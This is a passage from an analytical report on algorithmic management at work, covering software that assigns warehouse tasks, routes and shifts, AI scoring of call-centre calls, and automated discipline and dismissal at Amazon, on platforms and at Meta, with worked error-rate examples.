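Because the system distributes the work of a whole building, some pickers have to get bad paths, where the items lie far apart. These pickers will look slow, and they have no button for refusing a path. One worker said that pickers get around this by logging out of the scanner and waiting about five minutes, until the system detects that nobody is on the path and gives it to someone else. When they log back in, they get a new path, probably a better one. Another worker avoided repeated trips by printing the barcodes for shelves and items and scanning them all at her cart. These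 tricks give pickers a little control, but logging out of a bad path just passes it on to a colleague.

People still made other decisions in the same buildings. One interviewee, who had helped run the picking department, chose who would pick each day. She tried not to give anyone a full day of picking, but admitted that on busy days she forgot and sent people to pick for ten hours.

In an Italian warehouse that Rani and colleagues visited, software also assigned workers to storing, picking and packing, according to the volume of goods. Its assignments stood unless a team leader changed them, which one worker said was seldom necessary. About 2,000 robots carried shelves to workers at fixed stations, where a light showed which bin to use. Workers said this made the job less tiring, but Rani and colleagues treat these answers with caution because a supervisor sat in on interviews. They also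 cite a 2022 study of similar Italian warehouses by Cirillo and colleagues, in which workers reported storing about 25% more items an hour. Like workers on Ford's assembly line, those workers no longer controlled the pace, because they couldn't control when the next robot came.

### Routes for drivers and postmen

Route planning puts stops in the order that minimises time or distance. The joint study describes a trial at an Italian mail centre with 32 employees. Postmen there used to sort the post by area and work out their own rounds, which required knowing the streets and even the house numbers. Now a worker scans each registered item once, and the software adds it to a list and calculates the round. Postmen print the list as it stands but can add any item the system missed.

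The software decides the list of stops but only recommends the route, so postmen may drive a different way once on the road. They did so during the trial because some routes took them past a house and brought them back to it later. Yet Rani and colleagues think it highly unlikely that a postman will normally depart from the route. An IT specialist at the centre credited the system with a large cut in processing times, and a workers' representative said it gave postmen more control over their time. Postmen now also cover a larger area.

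In France, the study found route-planning tools that combine data on traffic, delivery addresses and available parking to inform drivers before and during a round. As described, these tools advise the driver. The evidence is thinner than for Italy because it comes from interviews with people in the industry, not a visit to one firm. According to the study, the same data can be used to keep drivers under extensive surveillance.

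The technology itself does little to determine how much authority a routing system has over workers. The same study's literature review describes a British app that gave delivery workers a route they could not replace with another map, and withheld their pay if they logged off before finishing. The Italian system also calculates a route, but the postmen are allowed to ignore it.

### Shops and restaurants

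Managers often change schedules made by software. Indeavor's *AI Powered Analytics* cites Harvard research on 99 million shifts, in which managers overrode the software's schedule for 84% of them. The figure calls for some caution, because Indeavor sells scheduling software and uses the figure to argue for better data, and because an override may be as small as moving a start time by 15 minutes. Still, when managers change schedules this often, the software is in practice only making recommendations.

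Managers probably improve some AI-generated schedules by overriding them. One chapter of Kwon (2024), *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*, examines how managers can raise a store's productivity by overriding an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules staff. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* provides firmer evidence, though about ordering stock rather than scheduling. It describes a field experiment at a chain selling spare parts, where profits were 4.92% higher when staff could override the forecasts that went into an ordering algorithm than when they couldn't.

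One reason is that managers hear about events that a forecast based on past sales would miss. Equitable Growth's *How corporate headquarters could support store managers in providing predictable work schedules* quotes a manager at the clothing chain Gap who had four days' notice of a visit from head office and had to add 100 to 150 hours of work to prepare the shop.

The software can also leave out costs to the firm itself. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* notes that many employers use algorithms that frequently change staff schedules to keep up with demand. This appears to save wages. Gap tested the opposite policy in a nine-month experiment in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago in 2015 and 2016, in which some of the stores gave staff steadier hours. Productivity in those stores rose by 5.1%, with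 sales up 3.3% and hours of labour down 1.8%. Although the experiment did not compare software with managers, its result suggests that a program underestimates the firm's costs if it treats last-minute changes as free.

A firm could add a penalty for each late schedule change, but it would struggle to find one penalty that suits every shop. An analysis of 280 million shifts at 20 US retail chains (Harvard Business Review, 2026) found that which features of a schedule make people stay or leave varies by location and employee group. It recommends leaving frontline managers room to adapt schedules locally.

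Some suppliers already promise schedules that managers won't need to edit. Harri, which sells software to restaurants, advertises a finished schedule in under 30 seconds with "no tweaking". In a trade article, its chief executive, Fryer (2026), more modestly presents AI as a "co-pilot" that helps managers through a busy shift. A restaurant that published Harri's schedule without reading it would be letting the software decide alone, but an advertisement is not evidence that restaurants do this.

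### Hospitals

The joint study also covered two French public hospitals with overcrowded emergency departments. At one of them, software combines past admissions with weather, traffic and local events to forecast hourly arrivals several days ahead, with a reported accuracy of more than 90%. It then proposes a rota that respects shift rules and personal constraints, and the hospital's managers make the final decision. The general manager said that the hospital used to replace anyone on leave immediately, and now checks first whether it needs to. This saves the head of department about an hour a week.

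The second hospital uses a tool that helps sort patients by urgency and find free beds. Searching for beds used to take emergency doctors about two and a half hours a day. Staff are free to ignore the tool, and they had good reason to in its first week, when it misclassified 20% of patients.

*Algorithmic Management in the Healthcare Sector* (Bisaschi, Calderoni and colleagues, 2025) reports that such tools shortened waiting times in French emergency rooms and reduced stress among staff. It shares several authors with the joint study and also covers two French and four Italian hospitals, so it probably adds little independent evidence. Neither study compares the hospitals with similar ones that lacked the tools. Many of the French staff called the technology "silent", because the steps of their own work had not changed.

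Software has gone further at a public psychiatric clinic in Bangalore, where it assigns each patient to a doctor based on language, the doctor's workload and whether it is the patient's first visit. A counsellor oversees the assignments, so the arrangement is close to one in which software decides unless a person objects. According to the joint study, patients wait less than they used to, but the clinic also digitised its paper files at the same time, and staff had often needed hours to fetch them.

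### Why tasks come before shifts

De Micheli and colleagues share the view that software outside the platforms mostly assists managers. That view fits software that sets rotas better than software that tells warehouse pickers which item to pick next. The difference has to do with how often decisions are needed, how serious a mistake is and how easily someone can undo it.

New pickers at Amazon are expected to handle about 200 items an hour, according to Cheon and Erickson, or one every 18 seconds. A team of 50 would need 10,000 instructions an hour, more than any supervisor could read. Checking them would also cost more than it saved. If a supervisor who earns £18 an hour takes ten seconds to check an instruction, the check costs 5p. If one instruction in twenty is bad and wastes half a minute of a picker's time at £12 an hour, the average loss per instruction is 0.5p, a tenth of the cost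 of checking it.

A manager can check a weekly rota for 30 people in half an hour, at a cost of £9, while one missing cashier on a Saturday could cost the shop far more. Rota mistakes are also harder to undo than mistakes in assigning tasks. A picker sent on a bad route will have a new one within minutes, but an employee who learns on Friday that she works on Saturday may not find childcare.

Frequent small decisions also quickly show whether the software works. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes research on people who forecast demand for a company's products. They adjusted an algorithm's forecasts less as it improved, but reacted more strongly to poor forecasts from AI than from traditional models. If shop managers behave the same way, they should override schedules less often as the schedules improve, but more often for a while after each obvious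 failure.

The same order appears inside single companies. Amazon lets software set pick paths, but its managers have resisted a system that recommends how many people to put on a shift. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, says managers distrusted the recommendations, especially when these seemed to leave them short of people, and found "loopholes" to add hours. The managers may have had information about the day ahead that the algorithm lacked, or they may just have wanted a margin of safety. Their constant overrides seem to have made the system harder to improve.

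An Indian online grocer in the joint study splits these decisions between software and people in a similar way. In its local warehouses, where a picker fills up to six customers' baskets on one trip, software allocates the orders, which has eliminated the job of order allocator. In the central warehouse, a person still divides up the large orders, based on what they know about the pickers. The company's software could also set shifts, but managers usually do this themselves.

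In South African warehouses, software shows managers the day's orders, and the managers decide how many people they need. Workers told researchers that they sometimes learned at five o'clock that they had to stay until eight, and on other days went home at one and lost the rest of the day's pay. An employer that can pass the cost of a wrong forecast to its staff like this has less reason to check the forecast or keep a person in charge of it.

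### Work that leaves no digital record

Software can allocate a task only if it has data showing that the task exists, who can do it and when it is finished. Even Amazon's warehouses lack some of this data. Workers there distinguish "direct" jobs, such as storing, picking and packing, from "indirect" ones, such as restocking packing stations, clearing empty containers and training new staff. The indirect jobs involve few scans or none, so a manager usually has to assign them and often has to record them by hand.

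Out-of-date records cause similar trouble where the work is digital. Indeavor gives the example of a factory whose outdated skills list leads its software to assign someone to a production line they aren't qualified to run. Until the factory corrects the list, the software can only recommend assignments, and a supervisor has to check every one.

Employers can close some of these gaps by making people enter the missing data, but that only lets the software record the work. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees, who trained new workers at Amazon, had to type in a code to show that she was training, because the system would otherwise have shown her as doing nothing.

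## Monitoring and scoring performance

A warehouse scanner that directs a picker to her next location also logs how long she takes to get there, so an employer that directs people by software already has much of the data it needs to score them. Other jobs produce phone recordings, keystrokes, GPS positions or video. For decades, software could measure the length of a phone call but not the quality of the advice given. Language models can now attempt to judge that quality on every call, and call centres were among the first workplaces to use them this way.

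### From trace to score

Turning a trace into a score takes four steps. The employer captures something, labels it, combines the labels into a number and compares the number with a threshold. Typical examples look like this:

| Trace | Label | Measure | What the label can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barcode scans | Time between two scans | Items per hour | A blocked aisle |
| Keystrokes and mouse movements | "Active" or "idle" minute | Active hours per day | A contract read on paper |
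| Vehicle location | Above or below the speed limit | Speeding events per week | An out-of-date limit on the map |
| Video from a driver's cab | "Attentive" or "distracted" | Alerts per shift | A glance at a mirror |
| Phone calls | Pass or fail on each question | Percentage per call | A wrong word in the transcript |

Much of the judgement in monitoring workers lies in deciding how to label their activity. Software that tracks keyboard use will label an accountant "idle" while she spends forty minutes reading a printed contract, and a manager who sees only her total active time for the day cannot tell why it is low.

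The weights then determine what counts as good work. A post on the financial technology site Finextra gives a simple scheme for call centres, with four criteria weighted 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, and coarse language as a red flag. Suppose a bank uses the first three for greeting the customer, checking her identity and explaining things clearly, and the last for solving her problem. With 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the score is

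0.2 × greeting + 0.2 × identity + 0.2 × explanation + 0.4 × solution.

An agent who does everything right except solve the problem scores 0.6, and so does one who solves the problem and explains it well but skips the greeting and the identity check. The second call may have let a fraudster into someone's account. A bank that worries about this can give the identity check more weight, or send any call with a missed check to a supervisor, whatever its total score. The bank also chooses the passing threshold, and both calls would pass at 0.6 but fail at 0.7. It could test its scheme against later events, such as whether the customer had to ring again, but the method doesn't require this.

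In Finextra's scheme, supervisors use the scores of individual calls to find those that went badly, an employee's average can be used to motivate her, and top management receives the average for the whole centre. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, examined two systems for sales work (Salesforce and ActivTrak) and two for warehouses (Infor and Blue Yonder), and reports that they generate recommendations for managers as well as performance metrics.

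### Every call instead of a sample

Call centre supervisors traditionally judged agents on a few recordings. Armatis' *How Data and AI Are Transforming Quality Management in Contact Centres* puts manual review at 3–5% of interactions, a figure it credits to the consultancy PwC, while Puzzel's *AI Analytics for Contact Centre Quality in Europe* puts it at 1–2%. Both companies sell an alternative to manual review, so they have a reason to understate how much it covers. But low figures are plausible, because listening to a call takes about as long as the call did.

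Small samples lead to unfair judgements. If an agent handles nine calls in ten well and her supervisor listens to five a month, she has a 59% chance of seeming faultless in any given month. She also has an 8% chance that at least two of the five will be bad, which would make her share of bad calls look at least four times as high as it is.

Older software could check every call, but mainly for features such as length, silence or a certain word. A language model can answer questions about a transcript in ordinary English, such as whether the agent acknowledged that the customer was upset. McKinsey's *AI mastery in customer care* advises firms to start with the questions on their existing scoring forms, pick out those that can be answered from a record of the conversation alone, and write tailored prompts for each.

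The wording of these prompts affects the grades. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, had ChatGPT grade short texts on whether they were interesting, effortful and accurate. When they asked for all three grades at once, it sometimes gave the same grade and justification for several criteria, so they switched to a separate prompt for each. They used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but a call centre that puts its whole scoring form into one prompt should still check for the same fault. Language models also tend to grade generously, as many managers do, and seldom give the lowest scores unless the prompt pushes them to.

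Grading written work with AI can be much cheaper than having people do it. Almog and colleagues had 208 people write 20 texts each. Grading all of them with ChatGPT cost $11.67, or about a quarter of a cent per text, plus a day of programming. Three graduate students each spent 54 hours grading the same texts, which cost $6,480 in total, or 52 cents per text for each student. At ChatGPT's price, a firm has little reason to grade only a sample of its workers' output.

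Webex's *Building Trust in AI Agents* advertises a product that evaluates every call, chat and email in near real time, whether a person or an AI agent dealt with the customer. A firm could use it to compare the two on one scale. Some employers say they already do similar monitoring. In *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026), a spokesman for the British legal firm says that AI allows it to review all customer conversations. He says the firm uses the results to coach staff and meet the regulator's requirements, and that human judgement remains central.

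### Call centres in Britain

*AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how call-centre agents experience monitoring and scoring. It draws on a November 2025 survey of more than 700 workers at several British call centres, and on interviews with union representatives at eight. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents had their voices constantly recorded. This typically included sentiment analysis, in which software estimates whether the speakers are pleased, angry or upset. The share of agents whose every call is scored may be lower, since the 81.3% refers to recording.

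Employers introduced the software to make assessment more consistent and objective. Pannini and Benassi accept that analysing all calls makes it easier to spot recurring problems and the training that would fix them. However, some workers' scores dropped without explanation after employers introduced the software. Developers and managers usually assured workers that it analyses only the technical content of a conversation, but many of the union representatives suspected that it also scores tone, and that it may penalise certain accents and disadvantage neurodiverse staff.

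Neither agents nor managers can easily tell whether the suspicion about accents is right, because agents lack clear information about the criteria and many managers seem to have only a limited understanding of the algorithms. The article doesn't report a test of the software that would settle the question. Even if the suspicion is wrong, an agent who doesn't know why she lost points can't do much to improve her score.

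The scores also affect pay. According to the union representatives, sentiment-related measures can change the variable part of pay by up to 40%. For an agent who earns £2,000 a month, of which £200 is variable, that would be up to £80 a month. In some of the call centres, agents could ask a manager to review a call with a bad score, while in others reviews were hard to get.

### How a small error rate adds up

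Suppose a call centre has 500 agents who each take 1,000 calls a month, and its software flags coarse language by agents. Suppose also that one call in 10,000 contains such language, and that the software flags all of these calls but also wrongly flags one clean call in 1,000, perhaps because it mistranscribes a surname.

Of the month's 500,000 calls, 50 contain coarse language and about 500 others are false alarms. Ten flags in eleven are therefore wrong, although the software labels 99.9% of calls correctly. The chance that an agent gets through the month without a false alarm is

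0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.37.

About 316 agents, or 63%, are wrongly flagged at least once. If supervisors made mistakes at the same rate but listened to only five calls per agent, they would wrongly flag two or three people a month.

The harm depends on how the firm uses the flags. At six minutes a call, a supervisor could listen to all 550 flagged calls in 55 hours and throw out the false alarms. If the firm instead puts every flag straight onto the agent's record, most agents will have a false mark against them within a month.

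Random mistakes affect averages less, because they largely cancel out over 1,000 calls. This is an advantage of scoring every call, but it doesn't help with mistakes that repeatedly affect the same person. For example, an agent might handle 950 of her 1,000 calls well, at a firm that pays a bonus if the software passes at least 90%. If the software wrongly fails 2% of good calls, she scores about 93% and gets the bonus. If it wrongly fails 6% of hers because of her accent, she scores about 89% and misses the bonus in most months, and scoring more calls would only make her more likely to miss it.

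A manager who listened to ten of the roughly 107 calls that the software fails in this second case would probably still notice the mistake, because 57 of the 107 were good. The firm could also compare error rates between groups of agents, which would reveal the problem even if nobody complained.

### Strain and health

In large surveys, scored workers report worse conditions on average. Eurofound's October 2026 analysis of EU employees links algorithmic management to higher demands of almost every kind, above all the amount of work, time pressure and emotional demands. It also links algorithmic management to job strain, which it defines as demands that exceed a worker's resources, such as autonomy and support. Of the three uses of algorithmic management it covers, performance monitoring is the most consistently associated with poor health and well-being. People who are both monitored and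 under strain report more exhaustion, more conflict between work and family, and less engagement than the two factors would predict separately, though Eurofound describes this extra association as small.

Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani find a similar pattern in the AIM-WORK survey. Workers under algorithmic management have less autonomy, find it harder to take breaks and report more stress, and these problems tend to be worse for those subject to several practices at once. However, lost discretion and intensified work are most strongly linked to software that directs how and how fast people work, and less strongly to software that monitors them. This need not contradict Eurofound's findings, because its three questions on algorithmic management did not cover whether software dictates the method or pace of work.

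These correlations could arise in at least three ways even if scoring does no harm. Employers may prefer to monitor jobs that were already hectic, such as call-centre work, where agents face queues of impatient callers whether or not anyone scores them. Workers also described their software and their health in the same interview, and exhausted workers may be more likely to notice that software is monitoring them. Finally, employers often introduce several changes together. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026) reports on a Korean union survey of 168 call-centre workers, in which 60.8% said that AI had made conditions worse. But 63.1% had also dealt with customers' complaints about the AI systems, so at least some of the trouble came from the technology used to serve customers.

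Differences between countries also suggest that the software's effect is not fixed. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias, 2026) finds that the negative associations with job quality occur almost exclusively in Central and Eastern European member states, while those in Western ones are generally neutral. The paper attributes this difference to labour market institutions. That is plausible, since a union or works council can restrict how an employer uses a score, but the countries also differ in wages and kinds of work. The Nordic survey by FEPS doesn't fit the pattern well. Its respondents, all union members, reported less autonomy, heavier workloads and more stress, even though unions are strong in the region.

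Scoring probably adds to strain in some jobs, especially if pay depends on a score that workers can't check or contest. The surveys can't show how much. An employer could find out by introducing scoring in randomly chosen teams first and comparing their sick leave and resignations with those of the other teams.

### Output and quality

Almog and colleagues assigned evaluators at random, though in an online task rather than a real job. In November 2024 they paid 208 Americans to write captions for 20 photographs, with a $1 bonus for each caption in the top 30% for its photograph. They told about half the participants that ChatGPT would judge the captions, and the rest that a graduate student would.

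| | Told that ChatGPT would judge | Told that a person would judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 251 characters | 229 characters |
| Average time per caption | 85 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| ChatGPT's grade (out of 9) | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Human graders' grade (out of 9) | 5.07 | 4.97 |

People who expected to be judged by AI wrote more in less time. They were also about twice as likely to paste in text, which Almog and colleagues treat as a sign of outside help, including help from AI. Their captions were 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations worse than others of the same length, whether ChatGPT or people graded them. Almog and colleagues conclude that AI evaluation causes a hidden loss of quality.

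That conclusion depends on the adjustment for length. Both kinds of grader preferred longer captions, and expecting an AI judge led people to write longer ones, so the adjustment removes one of the benefits of AI evaluation before measuring its drawbacks. Without the adjustment, human graders slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT, apparently because more of them contained pasted text. An employer who cares about the finished caption could reasonably be content with this result, but one who needs to know what the worker herself can do would have more reason to worry.

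Motivation may explain part of the difference. Participants with a human judge said a high score would please them more, at 4.41 on a five-point scale compared with 4.09 for those with an AI judge. A session of about 75 minutes can't show whether this feeling wears off, or whether people with a job to lose would take an AI judge more seriously.

The experiment compares two kinds of judge, so it doesn't test whether monitoring itself improves work. Almog and colleagues cite older research suggesting that it can. In a field experiment in call centres, Nagin and colleagues (2002) found behaviour consistent with "rational cheaters", who cut corners when the likely gain exceeds the risk of detection. Scoring every call greatly increases that risk. But Dickinson and Villeval (2008) found that monitoring beyond a certain threshold reduces effort, and constant recording may well exceed that threshold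 for some workers. A 2024 study of professional tennis by Almog, Martin and two others found that umpires made fewer mistakes overall once an electronic system could overrule them, although the kind of mistake they made also changed.

Consistency is a more certain benefit. An unchanged model applies the same standard to every worker, while two supervisors may disagree about the same call, and one supervisor may be stricter on some days than others. In the caption experiment, one of the three human graders did not share the others' preference for the captions written for ChatGPT. But a model also repeats its mistakes, and an update from the supplier may change everyone's scores at once.

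### How people respond to a software judge

Workers may distrust even an accurate assessment partly because an algorithm made it. Almog and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Mok, Nanda and Anderson, which found that people consider algorithmic assessments less fair and less trustworthy than identical human ones.

University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss* (2026) summarises a January 2026 MIS Quarterly paper by Jason Thatcher and four co-authors. They analysed weeks of public debate over ClueBot, a program Wikipedia introduced in 2010 to remove vandalism automatically. ClueBot caught about 70% of the edits that people identified as vandalism, but it could also overrule contributors who had done nothing wrong.

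Contributors objected to the program. They could not alter it, but they could appeal to the committee that decided what it was allowed to do, and the committee could raise the matter with the developers. The developers refined the program's rules, limited its authority and created a formal way to challenge its judgements, and its error rate fell. Given the order of events, the objections likely caused the improvement, though one case can't prove it.

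Call-centre agents have much less leverage than Wikipedia's contributors, who were volunteers, argued in public before the program had final approval, and could leave without losing income. Pannini and Benassi found that employers often consulted staff only after deciding to adopt AI. Still, one result carries over to call centres. Workers felt less negative about sentiment analysis where they could more easily challenge a score and a manager could correct it. Those managers may also have treated their staff better in other ways, which could explain part of the difference.

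### When a score becomes a decision

A score is only advice as long as the manager can reach a different conclusion and sometimes does. Pay formulas are the clearest exception. If a sentiment score feeds into a call-center agent's variable pay and nobody has to approve the result, the software sets part of her wage. She may be able to ask a manager to review the call, in which case the software's result stands unless a person objects. Without that option, the software decides alone, even if the firm describes the score as a coaching tool.

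Other firms use scores to choose which calls a manager should hear. *What AI Call Scoring Still Needs a Human to Hear* (Webb, 2026), a trade article for building contractors, recommends that the software select the calls and the manager interpret them. This is a sensible use of a manager's time, but it gives the software some influence over what the manager believes. A manager who hears only an agent's lowest-scoring calls will think worse of her than her work deserves. Adding a few randomly chosen calls would correct this and would take little extra time.

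The volume of scoring also makes mistakes hard to catch. In the imaginary call centre with 500 agents, suppose the software gives 7% of calls a failing score, some of them wrongly. That is 35,000 calls a month. Listening to them all would take 3,500 hours, or about 22 people working full time, whereas the old sample of five calls per agent took 250 hours. Few firms that bought the software to save labour will hire 22 people to check it, so most of the failed calls will count against an agent without anyone having listened to them.

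Even a manager with time to listen to the call needs grounds for disagreeing with the score. If he doesn't know how the software arrived at 62%, he can only say that the call sounded fine to him, and he may have to justify the change to his own boss. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he keeps formal authority over the score while the software has the information. To find out whether managers or the software really evaluate its staff, an employer could count how often managers change a score after listening to the call, and how often the change affects the worker's pay.

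## Discipline and dismissal

A low score becomes discipline when a firm attaches a consequence to it, such as a warning, a smaller bonus or the loss of a job. In the OECD's six-country survey, 14% of firms used software to sanction poor performance, while 23% used it to reward good performance. Sanctioning was less common than rewarding in every country. American firms use all types of these tools far more than the others, so the average for the other five countries is probably below 14%. The figure doesn't show how many of these firms let a sanction take effect without a manager's approval.

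### Why rewards come first

The OECD suggests that regulation, the attitudes of firms and workers, and social dialogue could explain such differences, but it doesn't test these explanations. The cost of mistakes probably matters too. A firm loses £50 if software pays a £50 bonus to the wrong person, but if the software dismisses the wrong person, the firm has to train a replacement and may have to defend itself in court.

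If one automatic dismissal in fifty is mistaken and each mistake costs the firm £5,000, the average loss is £100 per dismissal. If a manager spends an hour reviewing each case, at £18, and catches only half of the mistakes, the firm avoids £50 of that loss and saves a net £32 per dismissal. By the same kind of calculation, it was not worth having a manager review the software's instructions to warehouse pickers about where to go next, because each mistake cost so little.

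A firm also needs someone who can explain a dismissal and answer for it. Among managers who use algorithmic management tools, 28% told the OECD that it was unclear who is accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% that they could not follow the software's logic. A manager can accept a rota he doesn't fully understand, but he would struggle to justify a dismissal to a union representative if he couldn't explain it. This gives firms a reason to use simple rules for discipline even when they have better AI, because anyone can check whether a worker has had six warnings in a year. Where the law restricts fully automated dismissal, the firm needs a person to sign off on the decision anyway.

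Sanctions may also achieve little. *The Amazon That Customers Don't See*, a 2021 New York Times investigation republished by SHRM, an association for personnel managers, describes experiments by an Amazon research team. The team found that prodding workers did not raise their productivity enough to be worth the anxiety it caused, and its members joked that giving a worker $5 would probably do more than a manager's criticism.

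### From a slow week to a termination notice

Dismissing a worker based on a metric usually takes five steps. The employer sets a threshold, and software issues or drafts a warning to anyone who falls below it. The warnings accumulate on the worker's record. When they reach a set number, the software recommends dismissal, and a manager approves it. A lawyer for Amazon, quoted by the NZ Herald, described a rule in 2018 that set the number at two final written warnings, or six written warnings of any kind, within a rolling 12 months.

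The threshold can be a fixed rate, such as 250 items an hour, or a position in a ranking, in which case somebody always falls below it, however fast everyone works. The Senate HELP Committee's *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024) quotes a 2024 reply in which Amazon told the committee that it compares warehouse workers each week with others who do the same job in the same building, and that the slowest 5% may face discipline.

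Suppose that 1,000 pickers are equally good, so that only luck, such as a bad pick path, determines who is among the slowest 5% in any week. If each appearance there led to a written warning, the chance that a picker would collect at least six in 50 weeks is

1 − Σ<sub>k=0</sub><sup>5</sup> C(50, k) × 0.05<sup>k</sup> × 0.95<sup>50−k</sup> ≈ 0.038.

About 38 of the 1,000 would therefore qualify for dismissal within a year despite being no slower than their colleagues. This calculation combines rules that Amazon described six years apart, and Amazon does not warn everyone in the bottom 5%, so the result does not estimate the company's actual mistakes. But it shows why a manager's signature at the end is a weak safeguard. The manager sees a file with six warnings, which looks like strong evidence of a slow worker, and can hardly investigate a bad week from nine months earlier. He has a much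 better chance of spotting bad luck if he looks into each warning when it arises.

### Amazon's warehouses

The lawyer's description comes from a September 2018 letter to the National Labor Relations Board, a US agency that handles complaints about unfair labour practices. The letter concerned a Baltimore worker's complaint about his dismissal. According to CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers*, citing The Verge's report on the letter, Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers in Baltimore for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018, roughly 10% of the staff there. The lawyer wrote that the system generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors".

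Amazon called it "absolutely not true" that an automatic system terminates employees. KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* reports that the company blamed an error by its outside lawyer and was trying to correct the record with the board. Even the lawyer's letter said that managers could stop a warning if a worker had a good explanation for a gap in her scans. A spokesperson did confirm to Business Insider that about 300 people had left the Baltimore site for reasons related to productivity, and said that terminations had been falling there and across North America.

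Later evidence shows more of how managers and software shared the work. The New York Times found that a single manager at Amazon's Staten Island warehouse could follow 50 to 100 workers on a laptop. If a worker spent too long "off task", the system attributed the time to her by default. Managers were supposed to ask what had happened and override the default if she had a legitimate excuse, such as a broken machine. They also chose which flags to pursue, and internal guidelines told them to take up only the "top offender" in each department per shift.

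A December 2023 warning that the Senate committee found in Amazon's records shows how such an objection can work. The system had logged 48 minutes of "unknown idle time" for a worker in one morning. The worker explained that he had gone to the toilet several times. His manager exempted 14 minutes for walking there and back, and gave him a first written warning for the other 34. The manager clearly examined the case, but he started with the software's total and left the worker to account for it.

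The committee's majority staff wrote the report under Senator Bernie Sanders and relied heavily on workers who had come forward, partly because Amazon supplied only 285 documents. Amazon rejected the report as an effort to support a "false narrative", but that objection matters less for the idle-time warning, which doesn't depend on a worker's memory.

Warnings were common. A Reuters investigation, reprinted by Claims Journal, reports figures that Amazon's lawyers supplied in another labour case. They cover all "disciplines", including warnings, suspensions and dismissals, in the year to April 2020.

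| Warehouse | Disciplines | Workers | Disciplines per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbinsville, New Jersey | over 15,000 | about 4,200 | 3.6 |
| Staten Island, New York | over 13,000 | about 5,300 | 2.5 |
| North Haven, Connecticut | over 5,000 | about 4,800 | 1.0 |

The last column overstates how many disciplines each person received, because Amazon replaced its hourly staff so quickly. At the annual turnover of roughly 150% that the New York Times reports, about 13,000 different people would have worked at Staten Island during the year, for an average of about one discipline each. Turnover is unlikely to explain why Robbinsville issued more than three times as many per worker as North Haven. Local managers probably influenced the numbers a good deal. An internal Amazon analysis also suggests this, because it showed that managers wrote up more people for behaviour, attendance and safety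 when the company paused discipline for speed and quality early in the pandemic.

Some workers were reprimanded for very small lapses. One in New Jersey received a reprimand at 2:57 a.m. for being off task for six minutes during that shift. Another, in New York, received one for four wrong picks in a week, despite picking more than 15,800 items correctly, an accuracy of 99.97%. Amazon told Reuters that such write-ups no longer reflect its policies, and that since 2021 it has averaged time off task over a longer period. It also said that less than a quarter of its feedback concerns shortcomings, mostly in attendance, but Reuters could not verify this.

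Dismissals for low productivity seem to be much rarer than warnings. Amazon says they made up less than 1% of terminations in 2019, counting both slow work and time off task. It also told the Senate committee that few people lose their jobs under its ranking system. The 2019 figure is hard to reconcile with the 300 dismissals in Baltimore over thirteen months. At the company's usual loss of 3% of hourly staff a week, a warehouse of 3,000 would have lost about 5,000 people in that time, and the dismissals would be 6% of that total. Baltimore may have been unusually strict, or Amazon may have relaxed its rules by 2019, as its statement about falling terminations suggests. Neither figure includes people who left before Amazon could dismiss them, such as a 60-year-old recruit on Staten Island who had a low rate, felt stressed and quit after 11 days.

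A worker could also lose her job without the usual steps. Dayana Santos, whose managers had praised her for months, arrived late one day because of her bus. Her managers moved her to picking, but her station was occupied, and she built up time off task while looking for another. Amazon dismissed her that afternoon. It then contested her unemployment benefits, but a judge sided with her because she had never received a warning and Amazon hadn't proved that she was off task.

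Other workers lost their jobs because of missing data. In 2020, office staff in India had to copy approved leave into Amazon's attendance records by hand. When they fell behind, people on approved leave received notices that they would be dismissed for abandoning their jobs. One man trying to return from leave couldn't reach anybody to correct the mistake, and the software dismissed him without anyone judging his work. Amazon offered him his job back after reporters asked about him.

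With warnings, Amazon's system came closest to making decisions that took effect unless a person objected. Amazon's lawyer and its spokespeople gave incompatible accounts of the final dismissal, and the documents don't show which was right.

### Suspended accounts

On a delivery or ride-hailing platform, a sanction can take effect immediately because the worker cannot work without the app. An Amazon picker who disputes a warning is still at work the next day, whereas a driver whose account the platform has suspended earns nothing until someone restores it. If he normally makes €120 a day and the platform clears him of a false accusation after ten working days, he has lost €1,200.

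The distinction between suspension and permanent removal is less important than it sounds, because a suspension of several weeks can leave a driver unable to pay his rent, and he may have to find other work before anyone reviews his case. In the Dutch case over automated suspensions, Uber's denial was about permanent removal.

Platforms have a good reason to suspend some people before a review. If a selfie suggests that a stranger is using a driver's account, leaving the account open for two days could endanger passengers. That argument doesn't apply to low ratings, which build up over many trips and leave the company time to have someone review them first. For suspected fraud, a platform could suspend at once, promise a review within a day and pay for lost time if the suspicion proves wrong. EU states have agreed on common protections in the Platform Work Directive, but at the end of November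 Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) was still urging them to write these into national law.

### Meta's layoffs

The most prominent recent dispute in ordinary employment concerns Meta, which announced in 2026 that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. Twenty-six of the employees selected for layoffs sued in July, alleging that AI systems had scored and ranked staff for the cuts. *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) lists the alleged systems, which include an internal AI assistant, agents trained on employees' own messages and documents, productivity scores drawn from keystrokes and browser history, counts of how much AI each person used, and AI-assisted performance reviews.

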